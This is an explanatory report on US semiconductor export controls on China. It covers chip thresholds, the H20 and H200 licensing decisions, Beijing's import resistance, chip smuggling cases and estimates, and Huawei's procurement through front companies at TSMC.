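# US semiconductor export controls on China: how well they work, and whether abundant electricity can make up for weaker chips

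## What do the controls restrict, and what were they meant to achieve?

US semiconductor export controls on China limit which advanced chips and chipmaking machines companies may supply to Chinese buyers. The present system dates from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, restricted sales of the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). BIS has rewritten the rules several times since, most recently in November 2026. Chinese companies still build capable AI models, and analysts disagree about whether the controls have failed, succeeded or only slowed China's progress. Judging between these views requires knowing what the controls cover, what officials wanted from them, and what China would have today without them.

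### What an AI chip consists of

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to train AI models or run them for users (inference). Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). AI work consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can do many multiplications at once. The American company Nvidia dominates the market, and analysts often convert quantities of other chips into equivalents of its H100.

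*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how a datacenter GPU works. Its processor holds groups of small cores, which multiply numbers and add up the results. Memory outside the processor stores the numbers until the cores need them. Most of the best accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor, while cheaper products use a slower kind common in gaming cards. Links such as Nvidia's NVLink pass data between GPUs, which matters because the largest models need thousands of GPUs working on one job.

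A buyer will look first at calculating speed, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). But a high rated speed is of little use if the cores sit idle waiting for data. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes that move between memory and processor each second, often limits how fast a model answers users, because the chip has to read through much of the model for every word it produces. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit calculating speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. Power draw doubled only about every 15 years, so performance per watt rose quickly.

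Nvidia has used the gaps between these quantities to design chips for China that comply with the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the company responded to the first rules with the A800, a version of its controlled A100 whose link ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. When BIS restricted the A800 too, Nvidia brought out the H20, which had fewer cores than the H100 but kept fast HBM, so it did fewer calculations per second but was well suited to inference.

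The total rated computing power of a group of chips is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, and the electricity they need is that total divided by their performance per watt. In a hypothetical case, a strong chip performs four units of calculation and draws one kilowatt, while a weak chip performs one unit and draws half a kilowatt. Four weak chips match the strong chip's rated computing power but draw two kilowatts. A country short of good chips can try to compensate with more weak chips and more electricity, if it can get enough chips and enough memory to go with them.

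US regulators rank chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, about the same as the H100. TPP doesn't count memory or the links between chips, and limiting each chip's TPP doesn't limit how many chips a buyer can collect. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times, and calculated that recent changes in US policy could shrink it to 3.54 times. Both figures compare individual chips, so they don't measure how much computing power China obtains in total.

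### Three kinds of goods

The controls restrict finished chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking equipment. Sellers need a licence to export finished chips that exceed performance thresholds set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The October 2022 thresholds covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. A year later, BIS added thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density (TPP relative to chip area) to cover versions altered to fall below the original limits.

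In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). Some experts regard this memory as a key chokepoint for Chinese accelerators, including the Ascend series from Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips. A Chinese firm may have a good processor and still lack the memory to turn it into a competitive accelerator.

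The equipment controls aim further back, at China's ability to make chips of its own. In 2022 BIS drew the line by what a factory produces. As Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out, a supplier needs a licence to ship to a Chinese plant that makes any of the following:

- logic chips (processors) with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, where the number names a generation of manufacturing and a smaller one generally means denser, more efficient chips;
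- DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, with a half-pitch (half the spacing between its repeating lines) of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

The same rules cover the parts Chinese companies would need to build their own chipmaking machines, and they bar Americans from helping advanced Chinese plants without a licence. Lithography machines, which print circuits with light, matter most. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines are the most advanced, and their maker has never delivered one to China. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can make some of the same generations of chips by printing a layer in several passes.

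Equipment is probably easier to keep out than chips are. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that toolmakers build heavy machines in small lots, and that buyers need help to install and maintain them. Chips are made by the million and fit in a suitcase. GPU smuggling is therefore evidence of how well the chip controls work, but it is very little evidence of how well the other controls do.

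Much of the trade remains legal. The Congressional Research Service lists older generations of technology, materials, open-source technology and the training of Chinese staff among the parts of the supply chain still open to China in September 2025.

### Licences, blacklists and foreign-made goods

The basic legal tool is the licence. Exporters of controlled items must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which applied a presumption of denial to advanced chips bound for China until its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips to case-by-case review. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. They also require the recipient to screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.

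A licence doesn't guarantee a sale, so counting approvals as deliveries would overstate how many chips the policy let through. US officials approved about 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures that Reuters reported and 24 Chasa relayed in *САЩ са разрешили износа на близо 900 000 модерни чипа*. How many arrived is unknown. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them, its interim chief executive said in remarks carried by izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*.

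The Entity List restricts exports by customer rather than by product. Suppliers need a licence to send US technology to the organisations it names, which BIS considers a danger to US security or foreign policy. Huawei is the best-known entry. The list covers only the units and subsidiaries that BIS has named, so a company can move a business outside the restrictions. After Huawei sold its Honor brand in 2020, Honor resumed dealing with American suppliers. BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies in 2025, but in November it suspended the extension for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

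Under the foreign direct product rule, a product made entirely outside the United States can still require a US licence if its maker used American technology, software or equipment, as most advanced chip factories do. BIS applied the rule to chips for Huawei in 2020, to advanced computing generally in 2022, and to more equipment and HBM in 2024. The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 keeps the worldwide version for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

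The latest rule also covers remote access, which means renting computing power on chips in a data centre elsewhere. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts the rule with BIS's earlier advice that a company selling computation as a service exports nothing. Unusually, the rule sets a limit on quantity. It requires a licence to supply data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP in total to Chinese-headquartered companies, which is about 750 chips at 16,000 TPP each.

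US controls rely heavily on the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only manufacturer of EUV machines and a leading maker of DUV machines, and Japan is home to other major equipment suppliers. Washington negotiated with both governments to bring their equipment controls into line with its own, though differences remain. Taiwan's leading manufacturer, TSMC, makes Nvidia's best chips and takes orders from designers all over the world. According to reports cited by CSIS, Huawei used shell companies to trick TSMC into making some two million chip components for Ascend processors. TSMC stopped production for the shell companies when it discovered the fraud, but the case shows how much the controls depend on whether TSMC can find out who its customers are.

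### What officials wanted

Three weeks before the first rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the thinking behind them in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in basic technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He also said the restrictions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had shown that export controls could harm an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces. *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that BIS officials repeated his phrase about the lead when they briefed the public on the October rules.

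The formal justification was narrower. Alan Estevez, who then ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said he aimed to keep sensitive technology with military uses from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". His colleague Thea Rozman Kendler said China was using its supercomputers to "monitor, track, and surveil their own citizens" and to modernise its armed forces. In the rule itself, BIS (2022) cited weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses as its concerns.

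One aim of the controls from the start was to slow China's own chip production. BIS announced that it was restricting China's ability "to both purchase and manufacture" certain high-end chips. The CSIS analysts, drawing on their colleague Greg Allen, describe a layered strategy that cuts off China's access to the chips, then to the design tools and machines it might use to make its own chips, and then to the components it might use to build its own machines.

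Officials now describe the controls' aims more broadly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) presents the November 2026 rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions through third countries. The announcement also commits the government to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, praised the rule because it would help protect America's lead in the AI race.

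These aims can conflict, and a success for one can be a failure for another. A military programme may need only a few thousand good chips, so controls that halved China's national total would serve Sullivan's purpose but could leave the People's Liberation Army with everything it wanted. Legal sales create a similar conflict. When BIS approved the H20 for China in August 2025, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, it added to Chinese computing power. Some advocates of such sales accept this in the hope of keeping Chinese firms dependent on American products.

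### Delaying China and denying it

Export controls can deny China a technology altogether or delay its access, so that it gets the technology later, in smaller amounts or at a higher price. Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022) draws this distinction, saying the restrictions were meant to "deny" China certain technology and to "inhibit" its domestic manufacturing. Despite its name, a "presumption of denial" is only a rule for handling licence applications. BIS can refuse every application and the goods may still reach China by another route.

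Export controls could plausibly deny China a few items, above all EUV machines, but they were never likely to deny it chips. The CSIS analysts argue that controls "cannot halt all exports", that they have "briefly set back" Chinese development, and that they are at best a short-term palliative. The first point is hard to dispute, but it is an objection to a goal of denial, and Sullivan had asked for a lead. A lead gives the US time, which can be valuable even if China eventually catches up.

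A two-year delay might be decisive if AI advances quickly in that time and the leader uses the time well. But it might not be worth it if the restrictions push China to build its own chip industry faster than it otherwise would have. The CSIS analysts take the second view, which should be judged against the evidence on Chinese production.

### How to judge the results

No single number can settle whether the controls work. Five yardsticks cover the aims that officials have stated and the price of pursuing them:

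- Computing power obtained: the total from licensed purchases, smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and domestic production, with the number of chips and their quality counted separately.
- Domestic output: how many accelerators Chinese factories can make, of what quality, and whether they can get enough HBM for them.
- Models and their use: how far Chinese AI models trail American ones, and also how many users Chinese companies can serve. A country may match its rival's best model and lack the chips to offer it to everyone who wants it.
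- Military access: whether the armed forces and their suppliers can get the chips they need, which a national total cannot reveal.
- Cost to the United States: lost sales and the research those sales would have paid for, a poorer view of what Chinese firms are doing, and Chinese retaliation, such as the restrictions on gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets.

For each of these, the right comparison is with China as it would have been without controls. Commentators often cite a strong Chinese model or a new Huawei processor as proof that the policy has failed, but the controls could succeed even if China still had some chips. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model startled investors in January 2025, had used Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to fit within American limits. Its success does not show what the company might have done with more and better hardware.

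American firms led in chips and AI before October 2022, so supporters of the controls make the opposite mistake when they credit the policy with the whole gap between the two countries. Comparing China's computing power before and after the controls doesn't isolate their effect either, because AI spending has soared in both countries and China would have bought far more computing power in 2026 than in 2022 under almost any rules.

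In a hypothetical case, Chinese firms would have had 100 units of computing power without controls, 90 imported and 10 made at home. With controls, they import, smuggle or rent 40 and make 20. The controls have reduced foreign supply by 50 units but raised domestic production by 10, so China has 40 fewer units overall. If domestic factories keep growing faster than they would have without controls, the effect could shrink further or, after some years, reverse.

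Analysts can only estimate what would have happened in China without the controls, and the available evidence is imperfect. In one half-year, American companies sought permission to send China more than 3.4 million chips, and officials approved 879,000. The gap suggests large unmet demand, but applicants may request more chips than they expect to sell, and license applications are an unreliable guide to what would happen in a free market.

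Beijing's own choices complicate the estimate too. The Chinese government set out in 2014 to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030, eight years before the controls that supposedly provoked it to do so. It has since limited imports of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, even where Washington had approved the sale. Without American controls, China might still have turned away some American chips, so part of its shortage may be due to Beijing's policy.

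## How have the rules changed since 2022, and what did they allow?

From 2022 to 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeatedly set limits on AI chips, Nvidia designed chips to fit under them, and BIS tightened the limits. The second Trump administration broke this pattern in 2025. It stopped sales of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again within months, and then agreed to allow sales of a chip with more than six times the processing power of the first. By then the Chinese government was turning American chips away, so US approval of a chip did not mean that it would reach China.

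### Limits, and the chips Nvidia designed to fit them

The October 2022 rule covered chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. BIS required a licence for a chip if its total processing performance (TPP) reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Because a chip had to meet both thresholds, Nvidia could avoid the rule by slowing only the links, as it did on the A800 and H800, its versions of the A100 and H100 for China. Slower links hinder training across thousands of chips but don't prevent it, as DeepSeek's use of the H800 showed.

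BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link test, so that any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also set a lower limit of 1,600 for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Without it, a buyer could have matched a banned chip by joining several small, dense ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS also began to require licences worldwide for certain work on behalf of companies headquartered in China.

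Nvidia announced the H20, L20 and L2 as replacements the following month. The H20 mattered most because BIS had set no limit on memory, so Nvidia could keep using high-bandwidth memory in it.

In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and extended the control to South Korean firms operating in China. The rule was aimed at Chinese chip designers who needed to buy memory separately, so Nvidia did not release a new chip in response. Chinese companies could no longer import HBM stacks on their own, but they could still import Nvidia's H20 with the same kind of memory already attached.

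### A worldwide rule that lasted four months

In its last week in office the Biden administration tried to control where AI chips went everywhere, and not only in China. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close partners needed no licences.
- Most other countries could obtain chips through data centres that BIS had approved in advance, up to a total amount of computing power for each company in each country.
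- China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial.

BIS also proposed to control the unpublished weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced American models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The allocations would have limited how many chips could be exported, which the thresholds on individual chips did not. They would also have made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips in third countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it considered a burden on American sales abroad. BIS did not address overseas renting again until November 2026, with its rule on remote access.

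### The H20 stops and starts

In spring 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia again began work on substitutes. One was the B30, which was based on its newer Blackwell generation and used ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. Another was the RTX Pro 6000D, also known as the B40. Over three rounds of controls, Nvidia had given up fast links, then processor cores, and then fast memory.

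The halt ended that summer, when BIS agreed to license the H20 and a comparable chip from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, in return for 15% of the proceeds. The deal's legal basis was shaky because, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, the Constitution prohibits federal taxes on exports and a separate statute bars BIS from charging licence fees.

The resumption of H20 sales produced almost no trade. In late August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not yet published a regulation to put the 15% arrangement into effect. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if the "geopolitical" issues were resolved. It sold about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's November earnings call. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition for the missing orders.

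### The H200 decision and its terms

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the United States (Covington, 2026). The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, along with the H100 and the H20. Nvidia had already succeeded Hopper with the better Blackwell generation, but Trump had declined to allow sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip designed for China. Still, the H200 was far better than any chip the United States had previously let China buy. Chris McGuire calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that it had nine times the processing power of the most powerful chip the existing thresholds allowed. It also had 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A.

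BIS put the decision into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Exporters can now seek case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. Everything above those limits still faces a presumption of denial, and so do shipments from third countries and sales to Chinese companies' sites abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security attached several conditions besides the volume cap and the screening of customers:

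- Sellers must already offer the chip commercially in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders.
- Production for China must not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment.
- The exporter must list any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

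The testing condition also made it possible to collect the money. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a direct sale to China would never touch American soil. Once the chips have to enter the United States for testing, the government can charge a 25% import tariff on them, which Trump imposed by proclamation the day after BIS announced the rule. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) suggests that this may be a way around the constitutional ban on export taxes. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.)

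The cap is half of each product's US shipments. BIS published no national total, so CNAS estimated one. It counted about two million H200s sold worldwide, plus AMD chips equivalent to another 97,000. It assumed that 85% of these, about 1.8 million, had gone to American users, and halved that to get roughly 890,000 H200-equivalents. The estimate depends heavily on the 85% share, which CNAS took from data on where AI supercomputers are located, not from sales records. CNAS thought the total could reach 2.3 million if the administration also licensed the H100 and the other chips that meet the limits.

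Even the lower number was large compared with China's own production. CNAS averaged two quite different forecasts to estimate that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. The administration can also change the rule or approve more chips than the cap allows whenever it likes. By May 2026 officials had approved 879,000 chips. If most of those were H200s, that was nearly everything CNAS thought the cap permitted.

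CNAS doubted that exporters could honestly meet the supply conditions. TSMC's chief executive had said its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, and SK Hynix, which has roughly 60% of the HBM market, had sold all its output through 2026. With supply that tight, almost any new H200 would use capacity that someone else wanted.

### What arrived

Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China around August 2026 (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026), more than seven months after the rule took effect. Its licensed chip sales then rose to a reported $2.4 billion in the October quarter. That total covers all licensed Hopper products, not just the H200, and Nvidia didn't break it down by chip (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

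Nvidia hasn't published the number of chips either, but two rough estimates agree. At an assumed $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report, says that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, so if each had received that many, the total would be about 100,000. Either total is perhaps a tenth of the CNAS estimate of the cap.

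Many more chips reached Hong Kong but not the mainland. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting there because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia can't have booked most of them as sales in the October quarter, since $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 apiece. But if Beijing let them in, they would add half as much again as CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in the whole of 2026.

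### Why Beijing blocks chips its companies want

China has discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips through security warnings, customs instructions and private advice, but has never published a ban. In the summer of 2025, soon after Washington cleared the H20, China's internet regulator raised security concerns about it, and in September it effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D. The same month, China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 merger approval, which oblige it to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs. Chinese authorities were therefore enforcing Nvidia's commitment to supply GPUs while discouraging companies from buying them.

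Chinese authorities treated the H200 in much the same way. CNAS reports that in January 2026 customs officials told agents the chip could not enter the country, and technology companies were told not to buy it "unless necessary". Officials also discussed exemptions for research and universities. CNAS compares this with 2021, when China used customs inspections to hold back fertiliser exports and could loosen or tighten the restrictions from day to day.

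Before the January rule, McGuire called Beijing's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". He argued that China was so short of computing power that any American chip would help, and that Beijing was holding out for better ones. Washington did later offer a much better chip, which fitted his explanation. But Beijing restricted that chip too, and kept restricting it while hundreds of thousands sat in Hong Kong and Chinese companies faced growing demand.

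Beijing may still be bargaining, this time for Blackwell chips. A simpler explanation for the H200 decision is that large imports would take orders from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers that Beijing wants to build up. CNAS thinks Beijing's ambiguity serves both purposes, because it preserves leverage in talks with Washington and keeps customers for domestic producers. The small deliveries suggest that Beijing will admit enough chips to ease shortages at its leading companies but not to end them.

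### The dispute over the H200

McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, made the best-known case against the sales. He argued that if Nvidia exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make at home in any year until at least 2028 or 2029. To avoid exaggerating the effect, he assumed high Chinese output of two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Split evenly among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the imports would give each company 750,000 chips, enough for one data centre almost three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, then the largest in operation.

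He assumed the three million before BIS announced the cap. CNAS estimates that the cap permits less than a third of that number, and roughly 3% of it seems to have been delivered. Deliveries have not reached the level he assumed, so his forecast has not been disproved. A weaker version of his argument still holds under the cap, because 890,000 H200s would equal more than two years of Chinese production at CNAS's 2026 rate. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, worked from the same cap and also concluded that the sales would "seriously boost" China's most advanced AI.

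McGuire measured the imports against what China could make itself, but Chinese companies also smuggle chips and rent them abroad. A company that already rents good chips in Malaysia gains less from buying H200s than one whose only alternative is Huawei. The sales would still have added a great deal, but less than this comparison implies.

Supporters expected the sales to keep China tied to American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months, arguing that keeping American companies out would only help their Chinese rivals. This reasoning is plausible but incomplete. Programmers who write for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch to another maker's, and a chipmaker without customers struggles to improve.

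But Chinese customers can become dependent on American chips only if their government lets them buy them. In the autumn of 2025 Chinese companies bought $50 million of H20s, when Nvidia had hoped to sell billions of dollars' worth, and a year later most of the H200s were stuck outside China. In December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, his AI adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Beijing seems to share the supporters' view that buying American chips creates dependence, and it has limited purchases for that reason.

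Supporters could reply that the controls taught Beijing this lesson, and that China would have kept buying if Washington had never interrupted supply. The on-and-off treatment of the H20 can't have reassured Chinese buyers. Their reply may be a good argument against the decisions of 2022 and 2023, but it gives little reason to expect much from new sales in 2026. Of the two sides, the supporters have fared worse, because their case depended on a prediction about Beijing's behaviour that has so far turned out wrong. McGuire's central claim, about what the chips would do if they arrived, remains largely untested because hardly any have.

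### After the Shenzhen summit

By mid-November 2026 Nvidia had suspended the trade. Kress, now interim chief executive, confirmed the halt to investors on 17 November without giving a reason, and Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no income from the licensed chips. Beijing's import restrictions would be enough to explain the decision, but the halt also came five days after Huang resigned over personal conduct, amid reports that he had a relationship with a businesswoman whom US officials link to Chinese intelligence.

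Huang's resignation removed the most effective lobbyist for chip sales to China and brought closer scrutiny of the sales he had won. Nvidia's board set up a panel to oversee national security policy and compliance with export controls. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought the company wanted to show regulators that "compliance comes first". Huang has not returned. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he indicated he would be willing to, but that the board does not intend to reinstate him. No published evidence shows that his departure changed the licensing terms, and the administration had already refused Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips.

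Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new rule on remote access took effect. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese account of the meeting, and that the White House had not yet published its own account. In a television interview that week, Trump suggested that the United States might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once those chips were no longer the most advanced. His administration is divided, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips.

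The 2025 truce between Washington and Beijing limits how far either government can go. Washington was to hold off on new technology restrictions in return for a steady supply of Chinese minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. American officials complain that the minerals arrive too slowly, and China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures over the remote access rule. Beijing has suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until the end of November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

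## How much restricted computing power reaches China through smuggling and overseas rental?

Chinese companies can get restricted technology without licensed sales. Smugglers bring American chips into the country, and data centres abroad rent the same chips to Chinese customers over the internet. Huawei also obtained processors from TSMC by ordering through front companies. Renting probably supplies the most computing power today, and it appeared to be legal until November 2026. All the estimates are rough, because smuggling is hidden and cloud companies don't publish how much they sell to Chinese customers.

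### How smugglers move chips

Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers are supposed to check who is buying. A smuggler therefore needs a buyer who looks acceptable, usually a small trading firm or data-centre company outside China, and a way to ship the goods onward without anyone recognising them.

In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a small Texas company called Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling in a case it called Operation Gatekeeper. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and his associates exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and their destination. At $25,000 a chip, that is about 6,400 GPUs.

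Prosecutors charged two other men in the same operation. One allegedly used straw buyers, who claimed their orders were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, so that the chips could be exported as ordinary computer parts. Hsu admitted his part, but the account of the relabelling came from charging documents.

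A larger case followed in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Supermicro, a Californian server maker, including one of its co-founders. According to the indictment, a Southeast Asian firm bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and the defendants arranged for servers to be sent on to China in unmarked boxes. Prosecutors valued the servers diverted in a few weeks of spring 2025 at more than $510 million. If a server with eight GPUs cost $300,000 to $400,000, that would be 10,000 to 14,000 GPUs. The indictment did not charge Supermicro itself, and prosecutors still have to prove its allegations.

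The defendants also allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers to satisfy inspectors. If so, they defeated the most direct check available, an in-person count of the machines. An exporter who only reads a customer's paperwork would be even less likely to notice such a deception.

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, is the most prominent suspect and the hardest case to judge. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes the company as "suspected of diverting" advanced Nvidia chips to China and reports that it provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia.

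Megaspeed broke US law if it shipped restricted chips to China, but if it kept them in Malaysia and rented them out, it was doing what many of its competitors did openly. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiries had found no reason to think the chips had been diverted, although it had an obvious interest in finding none.

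Singapore's police opened an investigation into Megaspeed, but no court has found against the company. Washington has not put it on the Entity List either, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has faced criticism for that decision, according to Singh (2026), in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Megaspeed's purchases were very large, so an analyst who counts its chips as smuggled will get a much higher smuggling total than one who counts them as rented.

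### How many chips are smuggled

The best-known estimate comes from a working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, which CNAS published in June 2025. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. They used press reports of particular deals and dealers, along with advertisements for restricted chips in China, and then allowed for unreported trade. The result depends heavily on that allowance. Hsu's 6,400 chips would be less than 5% of the central estimate, so either most of the trade goes undetected or the estimate is too high.

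Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that smugglers had probably brought in tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips, compared with about one million GPUs that Nvidia delivered legally in 2024. This estimate is towards the bottom of the CNAS range.

Chip counts understate what smuggling adds, because most smuggled chips are better than those China can buy legally. An H100 has nearly seven times the TPP of an H20. If all 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate were H100s, they would match the rated speed of more than 900,000 H20s, though not their total memory. Smuggling at Epoch's level would add much less, but 50,000 H100s would still match the rated speed of some 330,000 H20s.

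A 2026 simulation published on the website The Substrate forecast how much computing power China would acquire that year. It drew repeatedly from a range of possible values for each source of supply to produce a spread of totals. The results are in equivalents of the B300, an Nvidia Blackwell chip with 3.4 times the rated speed of an H100. The forecast for smuggled chips was about 20,000 B300-equivalents (68,000 H100-equivalents), with a 90% interval of 2,000 to 100,000 B300-equivalents.

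The simulation put smuggling at an average of about 10% of the computing power China would acquire in 2026. The median forecasts were 20,000 B300-equivalents smuggled and 320,000 acquired in total, which gives a share of about 6%. Both figures can be right, since a few scenarios with very heavy smuggling raise the average.

In the forecast, legally imported H200s made up about 60% of the total, or around 650,000 chips. Nvidia seems to have delivered about 100,000. If the rest of the forecast was accurate, China acquired only about half as much computing power as predicted, and 20,000 smuggled B300-equivalents would be about 13% of the smaller total. Smuggling may also have risen to fill part of the gap, since Chinese companies that couldn't get the H200s they had ordered had more reason to buy smuggled chips.

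Based on these figures, smuggling is a useful supplement to China's computing power, but it could matter much more to a single company. A laboratory with 10,000 smuggled Blackwell chips could train a strong model, even if those chips were a small share of the national total. The estimates vary too widely to show whether enforcement has reduced smuggling since 2024.

### Processors and memory for Huawei

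Huawei's use of front companies at TSMC probably gave China more computing power than any smuggling ring that prosecutors have described. TSMC couldn't make advanced chips for Huawei without a US licence, but other Chinese designers could still place orders if their chips fell below the limits. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei Ascend processor and found silicon from TSMC inside it. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered a matching part. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but BIS added it to the Entity List in January 2025.

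A later industry estimate is 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon that carry a processor's circuits), up from CSIS's figure of two million. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so 2.9 million would be enough for 1.45 million chips. Each chip has roughly four-fifths of the rated speed of an H100, so together they would equal more than a million H100s. This is a maximum, because Huawei loses some dies in assembly and used others in the weaker 910B. Even half of it would be several times the central estimate of a year's smuggling.

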